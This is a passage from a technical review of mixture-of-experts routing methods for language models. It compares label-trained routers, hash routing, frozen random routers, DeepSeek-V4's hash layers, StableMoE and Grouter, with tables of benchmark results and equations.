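The table shows average accuracy on three mathematics and three general benchmarks:

| Method | Gemma3-4B, mathematics | Gemma3-4B, general | Llama3.1-8B, mathematics | Llama3.1-8B, general |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 40.8% | 59.2% | 38.3% | 63.4% |
| Expert | 53.3% | 52.5% | 54.9% | 48.9% |
| Equal average of both predictions | 55.8% | 58.3% | 59.4% | 56.4% |
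| Router trained on critical points | 56.1% | 61.4% | 60.4% | 62.8% |

The equal average uses no router or labels and already does well. On the mean of subject and general accuracy, the router beats it by 1.7 points for Gemma and 3.7 for Llama. In the medical experiments, the margins are 0.1 and 1.5 points.

Much of the router's success comes from blending. When Ki and colleagues made it choose one model, using a threshold of 0.5, its overall score on the mathematics setting fell from 60.2% to 57.2%, averaged over Gemma and Llama. The equal average scored 57.5%. So when choosing a single model, the router was no more accurate than a fixed mixture, though it ran the expert far less often. A lower threshold might have helped, because the smoothing delays the switch to the expert.

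Ki and colleagues also compared their method with LoRAMoE and MoLE, which train gates over small adapters inside a single model. With Gemma and mathematics, LoRAMoE scored 50.4% overall and MoLE 55.8%, against 58.7% for the labelled router. But the labelled router could use a complete second model. When its expert was also an adapter, it scored 56.9%, about one point above MoLE. They did not test the same router on the same two frozen models with the language loss in place of the labels, which would isolate the effect of the labels.

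The labels have two weaknesses. First, they come from the data the expert trained on for six epochs. An expert that has memorised a solution predicts all of its tokens correctly, so every mistake by the base model becomes a critical point, whether or not the expert could solve a new problem. Stacking would avoid this by labelling each example with an expert that had not seen it, but would require more fine-tuning runs. Second, the labels depend on an exact match with one token, as Yoon and colleagues' measure does, so a token can count as critical merely because the expert has picked up the style of the data.

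With a much stronger external expert, OpenMath2-Llama3.1-8B, the router kept general accuracy at 64.1%, compared with 45.2% for the expert alone. But its mathematics accuracy was 73.0%, compared with the expert's 85.4%. The router evidently failed to call the expert in many places where it would have helped.

### Advantage over several horizons

A critical-point label records only whether the expert fixed a mistake at one token. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) measure the size of the improvement, and over a longer stretch of text. Their system, MemoryAthena, adds a memory vector to the hidden states of a frozen Mistral-7B model at two layers. The vector can come from a stored table ($E$), from a network that elaborates on the stored entry, or from a network that uses only the model's hidden states. Let $P_{s,t}$ be the probability that the model gives to the true next token after position $t$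 when it uses source $s$ throughout. The advantage of a generated source over the stored memory is

$$a_{s,t}=\log\frac{P_{s,t}}{P_{E,t}}.$$

To obtain these probabilities, Li and colleagues run the same text once with each source. The label averages the advantage over five horizons:

$$A_{s,t}=\frac15\sum_{k\in\{1,4,8,16,32\}}\frac1k\sum_{j=0}^{k-1}a_{s,t+j}.$$

The next token gets 29% of the weight, and the 31 tokens after it share the rest, so a source that helps with the next token but misleads the model ten tokens later can get a negative label.

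A router of about 535,000 parameters learns to predict the advantage $A_{s,t}$ from the current state while everything else is frozen. A stop-gradient on its inputs prevents gradients of its loss from reaching the rest of the system. When the predicted advantage and a confidence score are high enough, the router moves the stored vector $e$ towards the generated vector $g$, giving $e+\alpha(g-e)$ with $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. Otherwise it leaves $e$ unchanged.

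The same system also contained routers trained together with the networks that read and generate the memories, which allows a comparison with joint training:

| Selection rule | Average score, five question-answering tasks | Perplexity on validation text |
|---|---|---|
| Stored memory only | 37.65 | 8.57 |
| Jointly trained router, one source | 35.83 | 7.09 |
| Jointly trained router, mixture | 28.62 | 7.07 |
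| Router trained on advantages | 39.28 | 7.15 |

The jointly trained routers had lower perplexity but answered questions worse than the stored memory alone. The training loss was therefore a poor guide to the external objective. The better result in the last row may not be due only to labels, because only that router keeps the stored memory as a default. A jointly trained router restricted to a subset of the sources scored 37.74.

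Li and colleagues had less favourable results with a version for text classification. The router's perplexity was 8.83, but always using the source based on hidden states would have given 8.78. A router trained on differences in likelihood should at least beat a constant choice on likelihood. This one may have fallen short because its labels compare runs that use a single source for every token and both layers, whereas the router switches sources within a run. Lin suspected a similar mismatch in the labels for a lower-compute path.

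Average accuracy on the six classification tasks rose from 76.7% to 79.1%, but most of that gain depends on a threshold that Li and colleagues changed for one task, Yahoo Answers, after seeing test results. The usual admission threshold of 0 gave 45.9% on that task, far below the stored memory's 57.5%. Raising the threshold to 1 brought accuracy back to 57.4%. With the usual threshold throughout, the six-task average would have been 77.2%.

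Choosing the best source for each question in hindsight would have scored 3.0 to 9.1 points higher than the router on the question-answering tasks. Part of this gap is luck, as in Yoon and colleagues' comparison of 33 routes, but imitation error could also account for a good deal of it.

### Scored answers

Likelihood is still a step away from a correct answer. Ruan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *EKT-Router*, score the answer itself. Their router chooses among three frozen experts for questions about images and video, and can also request tools such as depth estimation. They run different routes $z$ on the same question and compute a utility $u(z)$, the score of the answer minus a charge for the tools. Where one route $z^+$ clearly beats another route $z^-$, the router's predicted utilities $\hat U$ train on

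$$-\log\sigma\left(\frac{\hat U(z^+)-\hat U(z^-)}{\tau}\right),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $\tau$ a scaling constant. The router trains on a separate set of questions, which protects it from experts that have memorised their own training data.

With the tools switched off, choosing an expert for each question scored 1.75 points higher than always using the single best expert. The gain is modest, even though the labels match the external objective about as closely as labels can. The three experts share one backbone and their strengths overlap, so there may not be much to gain from choosing well.

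### Correct labels, idle experts

In most of these designs, the experts exist before the labels, but designers can also decide in advance what each expert should do and impose the labels while the experts are still training. *From Local Prediction Error to Final Outputs* (Wang, Gong and colleagues, 2026), a theoretical study of experts shared between layers, shows that this can produce a perfect router with useless experts.

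Their construction has a shared path that performs whichever of $K$ operations the input specifies, experts that all output zero, and a router that always picks the expert with the correct label. Every output and every label is correct, but forcing the model to use a different expert doesn't change the output. If the operations always give different results and the forced expert is chosen at random, the output matches the operation in that expert's label with probability $1/K$.

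Wang and colleagues then trained small transformers on four operations over the numbers 0 to 30, with one expert meant for each operation. They forced the model to use a single expert at all four layers, without changing the request, and checked whether it performed that expert's operation.

| Training | Router agrees with labels | Forced expert's operation performed |
|---|---|---|
| Task and balancing losses | 33–38% | 25% |
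| With route labels | 100% | 95% |
| With route labels and an intervention loss | 100% | 100% |

For the unlabelled model, they first chose the matching of experts to operations that gave the highest agreement. This model already made no errors on 32,768 test sequences in each of three runs. The labels therefore could not improve accuracy, but they did change what the experts computed.

The experts learned their operations only when given enough data. With only 64 training sequences, the router still matched every label, but forcing an expert produced its operation just 37% of the time. A model whose experts do nothing would score about 27%, since some operations happen to give the same result.

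The intervention loss trains the model to perform the forced expert's operation. Wang and colleagues warn that, compared with route labels alone, this adds a forward pass and another target for every training sequence. The rise from 95% to 100% could therefore come from the extra compute or the extra supervision. Even after this training, forcing an expert at a single layer produced its operation only 33% of the time on average. The four layers produced the operation together, so a label on one layer's choice would attribute the operation to an expert that doesn't perform it alone.

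Li and colleagues build their labels from interventions of this kind, forcing each source in turn and recording how the loss changes. A source that contributes nothing different gets an advantage of zero. A label based on the data source or a cluster lacks this safeguard.

### The price of measuring

Labels are practical to measure in these designs because there are so few alternatives. Ki and colleagues run each model once over about 8,000 examples. Li and colleagues run one pass for each of three sources, plus one with the memory switched off. Their router has 0.3% as many trainable parameters as the networks that generate and read the memories, yet training it took about a third as long (11 hours against 32). Ruan and colleagues have to generate complete answers to get their labels.

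The number of routes to measure grows quickly with the number of choices. Three sources at each of two layers give nine combinations per token. Li and colleagues avoid measuring all nine by forcing the same source at both layers, which contributes to the mismatch with how the router is used. A layer that picks 8 of 128 experts has too many possible sets to measure, so Yoon and colleagues sampled a few routes for their router-only update.

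Measured labels can also become wrong if the experts are trained further, because they describe the experts at the time of measurement. They therefore suit finished components better than a large model in the middle of pretraining, where the measurements would have to be repeated. Labels from the data source or from clusters need no passes through finished experts, but their errors go unnoticed unless someone checks for them. A compromise that takes less compute than measuring every example would be to train on those labels and measure every expert's effect on only a few thousand examples, enough to estimate how often the label is wrong.

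## Hash routing: experts assigned by token identity

Instead of training a router on labels, an engineer can fix every routing choice before training begins. Roller, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2021), in *Hash Layers For Large Sparse Models*, did this with a lookup table that sends each token in the vocabulary to one expert. "Dog" might always go to expert 17, whatever the rest of the sentence. The experts learn, but the table stays fixed. Hash routing beat a learned router in several of their tests, mostly in models with a single expert layer. When other researchers put experts in many layers, learned routers usually did better.

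### How a hash layer works

If $x_t$ is the token at position $t$ and $h_t$ is the vector that reaches the layer there, the output is

$$y_t=E_{\mathrm{hash}(x_t)}(h_t).$$

The table assigns each token an expert based only on the token's identity, but the expert receives $h_t$, which also contains context from earlier layers. One expert runs per token, with no router matrix, gate weight or load-balancing loss.

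The simplest table assigns tokens to experts at random, but a few tokens make up much of any text, so some experts get far more work than others. The balanced version goes through the tokens from most to least frequent and gives each one to the expert with the least work so far. With two experts and four tokens that make up 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of the text, the first expert gets the 40% and 10% tokens and the second gets the other two. Perfect balance is usually impossible, because no table can split one very common token between experts. Validation perplexity was 23.16 with the balanced table and 23.22 with the random one, so balance had little effect on quality.

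### Hash layers against a learned router

Roller and colleagues compared the balanced table with a Switch router, which learns to pick one expert per token, multiplies that expert's output by its gate weight and needs a load-balancing loss. Most of the models had 11 decoder layers and trained on Reddit discussions. The dense models use about as much compute per token as the models with experts. The figures are validation perplexities:

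| Data and expert layers | Dense | Switch | Hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit, one layer of 16 experts | 24.90 | 24.00 | 24.01 |
| Reddit, one layer of 32 | 24.90 | 23.79 | 23.58 |
| Reddit, one layer of 64 | 24.90 | 23.65 | 23.16 |
| Reddit, one layer of 128 | 24.90 | 23.52 | 22.89 |
| Reddit, five layers of 16 | 24.90 | 23.00 | 23.21 |
| Web text, one layer of 64 | 28.85 | 27.41 | 26.99 |
| Wikipedia, one layer of 16, small vocabulary | 12.58 | 11.67 | 11.58 |
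| Wikipedia, one layer of 16, large vocabulary | 33.09 | 31.76 | 32.32 |

With a single layer on Reddit, the two methods tie at 16 experts, and the table's lead grows as the number of experts increases. Roller and colleagues suggest that learning to route matters more when there are few experts, and that many different routing choices can work when there are many.

The large Wikipedia vocabulary has 267,739 tokens, so each of the 16 experts gets about 16,700 unrelated ones, compared with 500 for the small vocabulary. Many of these tokens are rare, and a random table, unlike a learned router, cannot treat a rare word like a similar common one.

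The Switch results depend heavily on the load-balancing loss. Without it, the model with 64 experts had a perplexity of 24.80, hardly better than the dense model. With five layers, reducing the loss's weight from 0.1 to 0.01 raised the perplexity from 23.00 to 23.19, removing nearly all of the learned router's lead. Balancing has improved since 2021, through Wang and colleagues' bias and Qiu and colleagues' work on balancing over more text, so a current router would probably do better against the hash table.

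In a further experiment, Roller and colleagues gave the learned router a separate trainable vector for each token instead of the hidden state. This router could in principle represent any token-to-expert table, including the random one. It reached 23.43 with 64 experts and 23.26 with 128, better than the ordinary Switch router but worse than the fixed table. The shortfall must come from how the router trains or how the layer uses its scores, not from a lack of information. Roller and colleagues point out that in joint training each expert has to learn while the set of tokens it handles keeps changing. The balancing loss and the gate weight could also contribute, since the hash layer has neither.

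In a model with 4.5 billion parameters, the table also beat BASE, a method that learns router scores but assigns tokens so that every expert gets the same number. The hash model was ahead throughout the 40,000 training steps and completed about 11% more updates per second. This comparison again used a single expert layer. Roller and colleagues conclude that perhaps no existing method was routing particularly well.

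### What the table should depend on

The other hash functions show which properties of the table matter. All of these models had one layer of 64 experts and trained on Reddit:

| What determines the expert | Validation perplexity |
|---|---|
| Current token, balanced table | 23.16 |
| Current token, similar tokens spread over different experts | 23.17 |
| Current token, random table | 23.22 |
| Current token, similar tokens sent to the same expert | 23.90 |
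| Previous token | 24.16 |
| Previous and current token together | 24.19 |
| No experts (dense) | 24.90 |
| Next token as predicted by a dense model | 25.02 |
| Position in the sequence | 25.07 |

Routing by position adds as many parameters as the other tables do, but the model performs slightly worse than one with no experts. Extra parameters help only if the routing rule gives each expert a meaningful subset of the text. A token's position is almost no help in deciding how to process it, so each expert learns the same general task from a sixty-fourth of the data.

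The clustered table is the most relevant to proxy selection. Roller and colleagues grouped tokens by the similarity of their embeddings in a trained dense model and gave each group its own expert. This lost over 40% of a balanced table's improvement over the dense model. They suggest that experts are most useful for fine distinctions, which a model needs mostly between similar tokens. On this view, "Monday" and "Tuesday" should go to different experts because a single expert would tend to blur them.

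This casts some doubt on learned routers, which Ahrac and colleagues found to favour experts that have handled similar inputs before. Similarity may be a poor basis for selection even when it works as intended. But Roller and colleagues clustered context-free embeddings, while a learned router compares hidden states. Clusters can also differ greatly in how much text they cover, so spreading similar tokens over all the experts evens out the load as well as removing the similarity. The random table's moderate imbalance did little harm, but a stronger imbalance might.

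### The oracle hash

Roller and colleagues also used the table to assign experts by the next token, the one the model has to predict. Perplexity fell to 1.97. No usable router could do this, because the next token is not available at prediction time, but the result shows how much information the choice of expert can carry.

The vocabulary has 8,008 tokens, so each of the 64 experts corresponds to about 125 possible answers. If the next token is "Paris" and the table sends it to expert 40, then the fact that expert 40 ran rules out all but its 125 tokens. The expert can learn to raise the probabilities of those tokens and lower all the others. Since the expert's index $e$ is determined by the next token $x_{t+1}$, the uncertainty $H$ about that token splits exactly:

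$$H(x_{t+1}\mid\text{context})=H(e\mid\text{context})+H(x_{t+1}\mid\text{context},e).$$

A choice among 64 experts carries at most $\log_2 64=6$ bits. The dense model's perplexity of 24.90 corresponds to 4.64 bits per token and the oracle's 1.97 to 0.98 bits, a difference of about 3.7 bits. Essentially all of this difference came from the choice of expert, because the layer's other inputs contain nothing about the next token beyond what the context reveals.

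The oracle hash is therefore a warning about judging routes by the token that came next, as Yoon and colleagues did. The effect is much weaker in their measurements because their experts had not trained under an oracle, but some of the gap they found may also come from knowing the next token, which no router could know.

Replacing the true next token with a prediction removed the benefit entirely, because a prediction from the context adds no new information. The current token adds none either, since $h_t$ already contains it, so ordinary hashing must help by giving different tokens different parameters.

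Some learned routers can accidentally leak information about later tokens, which the model is supposed to predict. Clark, de las Casas and colleagues (2022), in *Unified Scaling Laws for Routed Language Models*, used a balancing step that assigns all the tokens in a batch together, so a later token can affect which expert an earlier one gets. They had to shuffle tokens between devices to keep large models stable, and they suspect that these models had been exploiting the leak. A table that assigns experts using only the current token cannot leak information about later ones.

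### Learned routing wins across model sizes

Clark and colleagues, at DeepMind, ran the largest comparison of fixed and learned routing. They trained 168 models on 130 billion tokens each. The underlying dense models had 15 million to 1.3 billion parameters, and the versions with experts had 2 to 512 of them in every other feed-forward layer. Each token went to one expert, chosen by one of three methods:

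- S-BASE, a variant of BASE, learns router scores from the gate weights and adjusts them so that the experts get roughly equal numbers of tokens.
- A reinforcement-learning router gets a reward according to the probability that the model gives to the correct next token.
- The hash divides the token's index in the vocabulary by the number of experts and uses the remainder. With 64 experts, token 1,000 goes to expert 40.

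S-BASE was best at every model size, followed by reinforcement learning and then the hash, though the hash still provided most of the benefit. According to the slopes Clark and colleagues fitted, going from 8 to 512 experts reduces the smallest model's loss by 13.5% with S-BASE and 12.1% with the hash. Both methods help less as models grow, and the hash falls further behind, with reductions of 7.6% for S-BASE and 6.0% for the hash in the largest model.

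They summarise this in a scaling law,

$$\log L=a\log N+b\log\hat E+c\,\log N\,\log\hat E+d,$$

where $N$ is the size of the underlying dense model and $\hat E$ is the number of experts, adjusted for saturation at both ends. Because $b$ is negative and $c$ positive, adding experts stops helping at $N=10^{-b/c}$. This point is 937 billion parameters for S-BASE but only 83 billion for the hash. The ranking is more trustworthy than the numbers, since a small error in $b$ shifts the cutoff by orders of magnitude, and Clark and colleagues expect it to rise with more training data.

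The number of expert layers explains much of the apparent contradiction between these results and Roller and colleagues'. When Clark and colleagues put experts in only one layer, the hash matched S-BASE or did slightly better. As they added expert layers, S-BASE kept improving while the hash levelled off. Roller and colleagues' figures fit this pattern. At 16 experts, the table and the Switch router perform equally well with one expert layer, and the Switch router leads by 0.21 with five.

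Clark and colleagues also had S-BASE choose an expert at the first expert layer and reuse that choice in all later ones. Its loss was then similar to that of hash routing. This suggests that the advantage of learned routing came from making a new choice at each layer, as the hidden state took in more of the context, whereas hash routing uses only the token's identity at every layer.

Using a different table at each layer could help by varying which tokens share experts. With the same table throughout, tokens that share an expert at one layer share one at every layer, while five independent tables with 16 experts each allow over a million combinations. Roller and colleagues found a clear gain from using different tables (23.21 against 23.74 with the same table), but Clark and colleagues found none when they permuted their hash from layer to layer. Neither group's experiments explain the disagreement.

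Some of the hash's deficit may come from dropped tokens rather than poor choices of expert. During training, Clark and colleagues capped each expert at about twice the average number of tokens, and tokens over the cap skipped the layer. Suppose commas make up 4% of a text. With 64 experts, the cap is 3.1% of the tokens, so the expert for commas would drop at least a fifth of what it receives. A learned router can spread commas over several experts according to context. This problem gets worse with more experts, although Roller and colleagues also found the table strongest with more experts.

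### Routers that never learn

A hash is one way to leave a selector untrained. Another is to give the router random weights and never update them. Fan, Messmer and Jaggi (2024), in *Towards an empirical understanding of MoE design choices*, tried this in a small language model with four experts per layer, two of which run for each token:

| Router | Perplexity, Wikipedia in four languages | Perplexity, English web text |
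|---|---|---|
| Learned | 9.91 | 22.63 |
| Random, then frozen | 9.81 | 22.69 |
| Random, redrawn at every training step | 11.75 | 26.88 |
| No experts, same number of active parameters | 10.83 | 24.39 |

The frozen router matched the learned one, while the constantly changing router did worse than a dense model. Consistent routing mattered because it let each expert specialise in the inputs it kept receiving. Fan and colleagues could run each model only once, so the small differences between learned and frozen routers mean little.

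A frozen random router is a weaker separation than a hash. Its score for expert $j$ is $z_j=r_j\cdot h$, with $r_j$ fixed for a linear router, but the layers below still learn to produce $h$. The gate weights pass the gradient

$$\sum_j \frac{\partial L}{\partial z_j}\,r_j$$

back to $h$, which lets training move a token towards a different expert without changing the router. Fan and colleagues make the same point when they note that the embeddings can adapt to the frozen router. The router's parameters are fixed, but its choices are not. With a hash of the token, nothing that the model learns can change the choice.

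Random routers did worse in experiments with much smaller experts. In *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts*, Ternovtsii and Bilak (2026) trained models of 76 to 85 million parameters with 1,024 single-neuron experts per layer, 12 of which ran for each token. A standard linear router reached a perplexity of 32.76, and a router with fewer parameters, based on cosine similarity, reached 33.93 in its best run. A frozen random version of the cosine router reached 35.03, slightly worse than the 34.49 of a dense model with the same active computation.

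Ternovtsii and Bilak also report 36.04 for "hash routing", but their hash depends on a token's position. Their result should be compared with Roller and colleagues' position hash, which also did worse than a dense model. It is not evidence against tables based on token identity. They ran the random and hash versions only once each, but the gaps between these and the learned cosine router are several times larger than that router's variation between runs. The title of their paper refers to five learned variants of cosine routing that performed almost equally well.

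Large experts may be able to compensate for a bad router, which would explain the difference from Fan and colleagues' results. With four large experts, half of the layer's expert parameters run on every token, and each expert can learn to handle whatever tokens it gets. A single neuron can adapt much less, and only about 1% of the neurons run, so picking the right ones matters more.

### The first layers of DeepSeek-V4

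*DeepSeek-V4*, a large open model, uses hash routing in the first three expert layers of both its versions, which have 43 and 61 layers, and learned routing in the other expert layers. With either kind of routing, each token goes to 6 of the 256 or 384 routed experts and to one shared expert.

Unlike in Roller and colleagues' design, the model still learns how much each expert's output counts. The code documentation in NVIDIA's *nemo_automodel.components.models.deepseek_v4.model* describes a non-trainable table with six expert numbers for each token in the vocabulary, alongside a trainable gate that supplies the weights. FlashInfer, a library of fast routines for running language models, gives the formula. If $S(x)$ is the set of experts in the table for token $x$, and $z_i$ is the gate's score for expert $i$, then

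$$g_i=\frac{\phi(z_i)}{\sum_{j\in S(x)}\phi(z_j)},\qquad \phi(z)=\sqrt{\log(1+e^{z})}.$$

The scores depend on the hidden state, so the weights can change with the context, but the token's identity fixes which six experts are used. In the hash layers, the gate therefore still weights the selected experts, which it learns well through joint training, but does not choose them.

The separation is therefore partial. A gate that put 95% of the weight on one of the six experts would in effect be selecting it, and could learn to do so using a proxy. But it can't select any of the other 250 or 378 routed experts.

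DeepSeek's account of the architecture and training gives no reason for using hash routing in these layers and no comparison with a learned router there. The hash layers replaced ordinary dense layers in the predecessor, DeepSeek-V3, not learned routers. Several motives are plausible. Close to the input, the hidden state is still largely the token's own embedding, so a learned router would have little information beyond the token identity that the table already uses. The table also avoids the difficulty of balancing the first expert layer under Muon, the optimiser that DeepSeek-V4 uses for most of its parameters. A third possible motive is stability, since DeepSeek traced sudden jumps in the loss to extreme values in the expert layers and found that routing seemed to make those values worse, a cycle that fixed assignments cannot feed.

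Roller and colleagues tested a single hash layer at different positions in the decoder. It helped more in the later layers than in the first, but even in the first it did about as well as a Switch router placed later. They did not compare the two kinds of router in the same early layer, so their tests offer only limited guidance on DeepSeek's choice.

Such tables cannot route image patches, which have no entry in the vocabulary. According to NVIDIA's documentation, the vision version of the model therefore routes image patches by learned scores in every layer and uses the table only for text.

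### What a fixed table rules out

Hash routing matched or beat the learned routers of its time in models with one expert layer, a small vocabulary and many experts. For models with experts in most layers, Clark and colleagues' results favour learned routing, by a margin that grows with model size. DeepSeek-V4 combines the two, using a table in a few early layers, but without an ablation it shows only that a strong model can include such layers.

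None of these studies measured proxy selection. A routing table cannot drift towards a proxy, because neither the task loss nor a balancing loss can change its entries, but those entries may still be poor choices of expert.

Take the word "bank", which refers to money in half of its uses and to a river in the other half. Suppose that two experts would give these losses:

| | Money | River | Average |
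|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 2.0 | 3.0 | 2.5 |
| Expert B | 2.8 | 2.4 | 2.6 |
| Best expert for each use | 2.0 | 2.4 | 2.2 |

If the table assigns "bank" to expert B, the average selection regret is 0.4. Choosing the better entry, expert A, would remove 0.1 of this. The other 0.3 would remain under any table, because no table can separate the two meanings. A learned router could in principle remove all of the regret.

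In a real model the experts would train while the table stayed fixed, and expert B would get better at "bank" in both senses, so these losses would change. But the table would never improve, even if every training step showed that expert A was the better choice. *StableMoE* (2022) similarly objects that a randomly built table limits how good a model can become, and instead freezes a small router that has learned to imitate a trained one.

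## Routers learned first and then frozen

A hash table always sends the same token to the same expert, but its assignments are arbitrary. A router that is trained and then frozen could keep assignments stable while making better choices. *StableMoE* (Dai, Dong and colleagues) freezes a router after the first tenth of a training run. A more recent method copies the router of a finished model and freezes the copy before the new model starts to train. Its reported gains are far larger, but the copied router may be using information about later tokens.

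### Routing fluctuation

Dai and colleagues object to joint training because the same token in the same text can go to different experts as training proceeds. The token then updates several experts, although only one will handle it in the finished model. Dai and colleagues measured this in a 60,000-step run of a model with BASE routing, recording every 500 steps which expert each token of a validation set went to. They then found the last recorded step at which each token's expert differed from its final one. That step came after the first fifth of training for 40.9% of tokens, in the second half for 29.1%, and in the last fifth for 15.4%.

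These figures show that choices changed, but they don't measure how much the changes harmed performance. A token whose two best experts have nearly equal scores may switch between them with little effect, and some late changes are probably corrections.

*Grouter* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern in a model with 550 million parameters, where routing changed a lot early on and then settled. The paper counts a token as stable only if its whole set of experts stayed the same between checkpoints. This is strict when eight experts run, because even if each expert had a 95% chance of keeping its place, only 66% of tokens would keep all eight.

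They also randomised the routing at different points in training. Doing so after 1,000 steps did little harm, but doing so later made the loss jump. Experts evidently come to depend on the inputs they trained on, which is the main argument for fixing the routing early.

### Learning, copying and freezing

StableMoE has two stages. In the first, an ordinary router with a load-balancing loss reads the hidden state $h_t$ and sends the token to one expert, $a_t$. Meanwhile, a much smaller router learns to predict $a_t$ from the token $x_t$ alone:

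$$\hat s_{t,i}=\hat r_i\cdot D(x_t),\qquad \mathcal L_{\text{distil}}=-\sum_t\log\frac{e^{\hat s_{t,a_t}}}{\sum_i e^{\hat s_{t,i}}}.$$

Here $D$ gives each token in the vocabulary a vector of 50 numbers. Training one model to imitate another is called distillation.

After 6,000 steps, Dai and colleagues freeze $D$ and all the $\hat r_i$. The small router now chooses the expert, $\hat a_t=\arg\max_i\hat s_{t,i}$, and the layer adds

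$$\sigma(r_{\hat a_t}\cdot h_t)\,E_{\hat a_t}(h_t)$$

to the hidden state, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. The original router's rows $r_i$ remain in use for the gate weight and keep learning from the language loss, as the gates in DeepSeek-V4's hash layers do. The balancing and distillation losses end with the first stage.

Since $\hat s$ depends only on the token's identity, the frozen router amounts to a lookup table with 50,257 entries. Like a hash, it cannot separate the two meanings of "bank", but its entries are learned. One expert got mostly adjectives, such as "high" and "free", another got numerals, and another got conjunctions.

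Roller and colleagues found that sending similar tokens to the same expert did worse than using a random table. StableMoE's table also groups similar tokens, but it did better than Roller and colleagues' balanced hash. This may be because StableMoE's balancing loss prevented the uneven load that their clusters probably had. But StableMoE also has a learned gate weight, which the hash layer lacks, so the comparison doesn't isolate the choice of table.

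### What freezing adds

The language models had one expert layer, with 32 experts in the base version and 64 in the large one. The translation model had two expert layers and translated nine languages into English.

| Routing | Base, test perplexity | Large, test perplexity | Translation, average BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| No experts | 22.58 | 18.19 | 28.31 |
| Switch | 19.20 | 16.21 | 29.70 |
| BASE | 19.69 | 15.75 | 30.16 |
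| Hash | 19.25 | 15.79 | 29.94 |
| StableMoE | 18.93 | 15.59 | 30.32 |

StableMoE came first in every column, by small margins. In the base model, its loss was 0.014 nats lower than the Switch router's. Clark and colleagues found that a token table compares best with learned routing when there is only one expert layer, so these conditions also favoured a token table.

Dai and colleagues tested the effect of freezing by continuing the first stage to the end of training. This gave a validation perplexity of 19.48, compared with 19.28 for the full method and 19.79 for Switch. Freezing therefore accounts for 0.20 of the full method's 0.51 lead over Switch, and the design of the jointly trained stage accounts for the rest. Using a frozen copy of a BASE router lowered perplexity by more, from 20.04 to 19.41, but the copy also replaced BASE's method of assigning all the tokens in a batch together,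 which may explain part of the improvement.

Training the router for longer before freezing it did not help. Perplexity was 19.28 when Dai and colleagues froze it after 10% of training, 19.34 after 25% and 19.41 after 50%. BASE-style routing is still changing a lot at 10%. Giving the experts consistent inputs therefore seems to have mattered more than training the router for longer, which agrees with Fan and colleagues' finding that a frozen random router can match a learned one.

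Dai and colleagues also tried replacing the table with small routers that read neighbouring tokens, freezing each after 25% of training. All did slightly worse than the table, which reached 19.34. A convolutional network reached 19.39, and Transformers with one, two and three layers reached 19.42, 19.38 and 19.65. Dai and colleagues suspect that a label naming one of 32 experts carries too little information to train a complex router.

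The position of the expert layer mattered much more. Placing it in the middle of the network gave 19.28, but placing it before the first Transformer block gave 22.82, hardly better than the dense model's 23.02. The likely reason is that, before any attention layer, a token's vector depends only on its identity and position. The chosen expert therefore mostly computes a fixed vector for each token, which the embedding table could have stored.

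### A router copied from another model

Xu and colleagues object that StableMoE's small router learns from a target that is still changing, while the language and balancing losses train the same model. Their own router, Grouter, learns from a model that has already been trained. It has an embedding layer, three Transformer encoder blocks and a final matrix that gives one score per expert. The embedding layer contains 50 million of the router's 60 million parameters.

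Grouter reads the raw tokens $x$ and learns to reproduce the scores $s(h)$ of the first expert layer in Qwen3-30B-A3B:

$$\mathcal L=D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\mathrm{softmax}(s(h))\,\|\,\mathrm{softmax}(G(x))\big).$$

Distillation often softens both distributions with a temperature, but Xu and colleagues omit it because Grouter has to supply the gate weights as well as the choice of experts. Grouter trains on 2.6 billion tokens of web text and then, after the adjustments described below, stays frozen while a new model trains from scratch. The new model's language loss therefore does not change which experts run or how they are weighted. This separation is stricter than that of StableMoE or of a frozen random router, whose input can still adapt.

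The new model uses one Grouter for all its expert layers. Xu and colleagues justify this by citing *Read-ME* (Cai, Ro and colleagues, 2024), which found that routing choices in neighbouring layers are strongly related. In the open model Mixtral, over 70% of the tokens that used experts 3 and 5 in one layer used experts 1 and 5 in the next. But even if one layer's choice predicts the next layer's, a single choice may not work well for all layers. When Clark and colleagues made a learned router reuse its first choice throughout the network, it lost most of its advantage over hash-based routing.

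The mathematical case for freezing compares two gradients for the experts, one under the current router parameters $\theta_r^t$ and one under the best parameters $\theta_r^*$:

$$\mathbf E_{\text{opt}}=\sum_t\left\|\nabla_{\theta_e}L(\theta_r^t)-\nabla_{\theta_e}L(\theta_r^*)\right\|.$$

Xu and colleagues treat this sum, which would be zero with a frozen optimal router, as the damage that joint training does. The weak point is that the formula requires an ideal router, $\theta_r^*$, that exists independently of the experts. The best routing depends on what the experts can do, and experts that start from random weights can't yet do anything in particular. The method also relies on another model's router being close to $\theta_r^*$.

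### Folding experts and adjusting the load

Qwen3-30B-A3B has 128 experts per layer, and a new model may have fewer. Xu and colleagues therefore run Grouter over the training data, count how often each pair of experts is active for the same token, and merge the experts that are most often active together. Each merged group's score is the sum of its members' scores.

Folding changes which experts are chosen as well as how many there are. Suppose experts A and B score 3.0 and −1.0, and C and D score 1.2 and 1.1. Merging them into AB and CD gives summed scores of 2.0 and 2.3, so CD is chosen even though A had the highest score. In a test on 5 billion tokens, merging by joint activity still gave a lower loss than merging at random or pairing busy experts with idle ones. For a model with more than 128 experts, Xu and colleagues add rows to the score matrix, and these have no counterpart in the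 teacher (the model that Grouter imitates).

The copied router also distributes the load unevenly on new data. Xu and colleagues correct this before the main training by updating only the router's final matrix on 50 million tokens, with a load-balancing loss as the only objective. The router's last training signal therefore reflects how busy the experts are, not how useful they are, though this step barely changed the new model's loss.

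Because the routing is fixed, engineers can also compute all the routes in advance and place texts on the machines that hold the experts they are routed to. This raised training speed by 33.5% on one server, 19.3% on two and 15.5% on four.

### The reported gains

The baseline is a jointly trained router with a load-balancing loss and a z-loss, the best of the alternatives that Xu and colleagues tried. The alternatives included their own versions of StableMoE and hash routing. The validation losses are in nats per token:

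| New model | Training tokens | Baseline | Grouter | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mini-GPT-OSS, 32 experts | 30 billion | 3.346 | 2.940 | 0.406 |
| Mini-DS-V2-Lite, 64 experts | 30 billion | 3.057 | 2.469 | 0.588 |
| Mini-Qwen3, 128 experts | 50 billion | 2.740 | 1.763 | 0.977 |
| Small-Qwen3, 256 experts | 50 billion | 2.633 | 1.648 | 0.985 |

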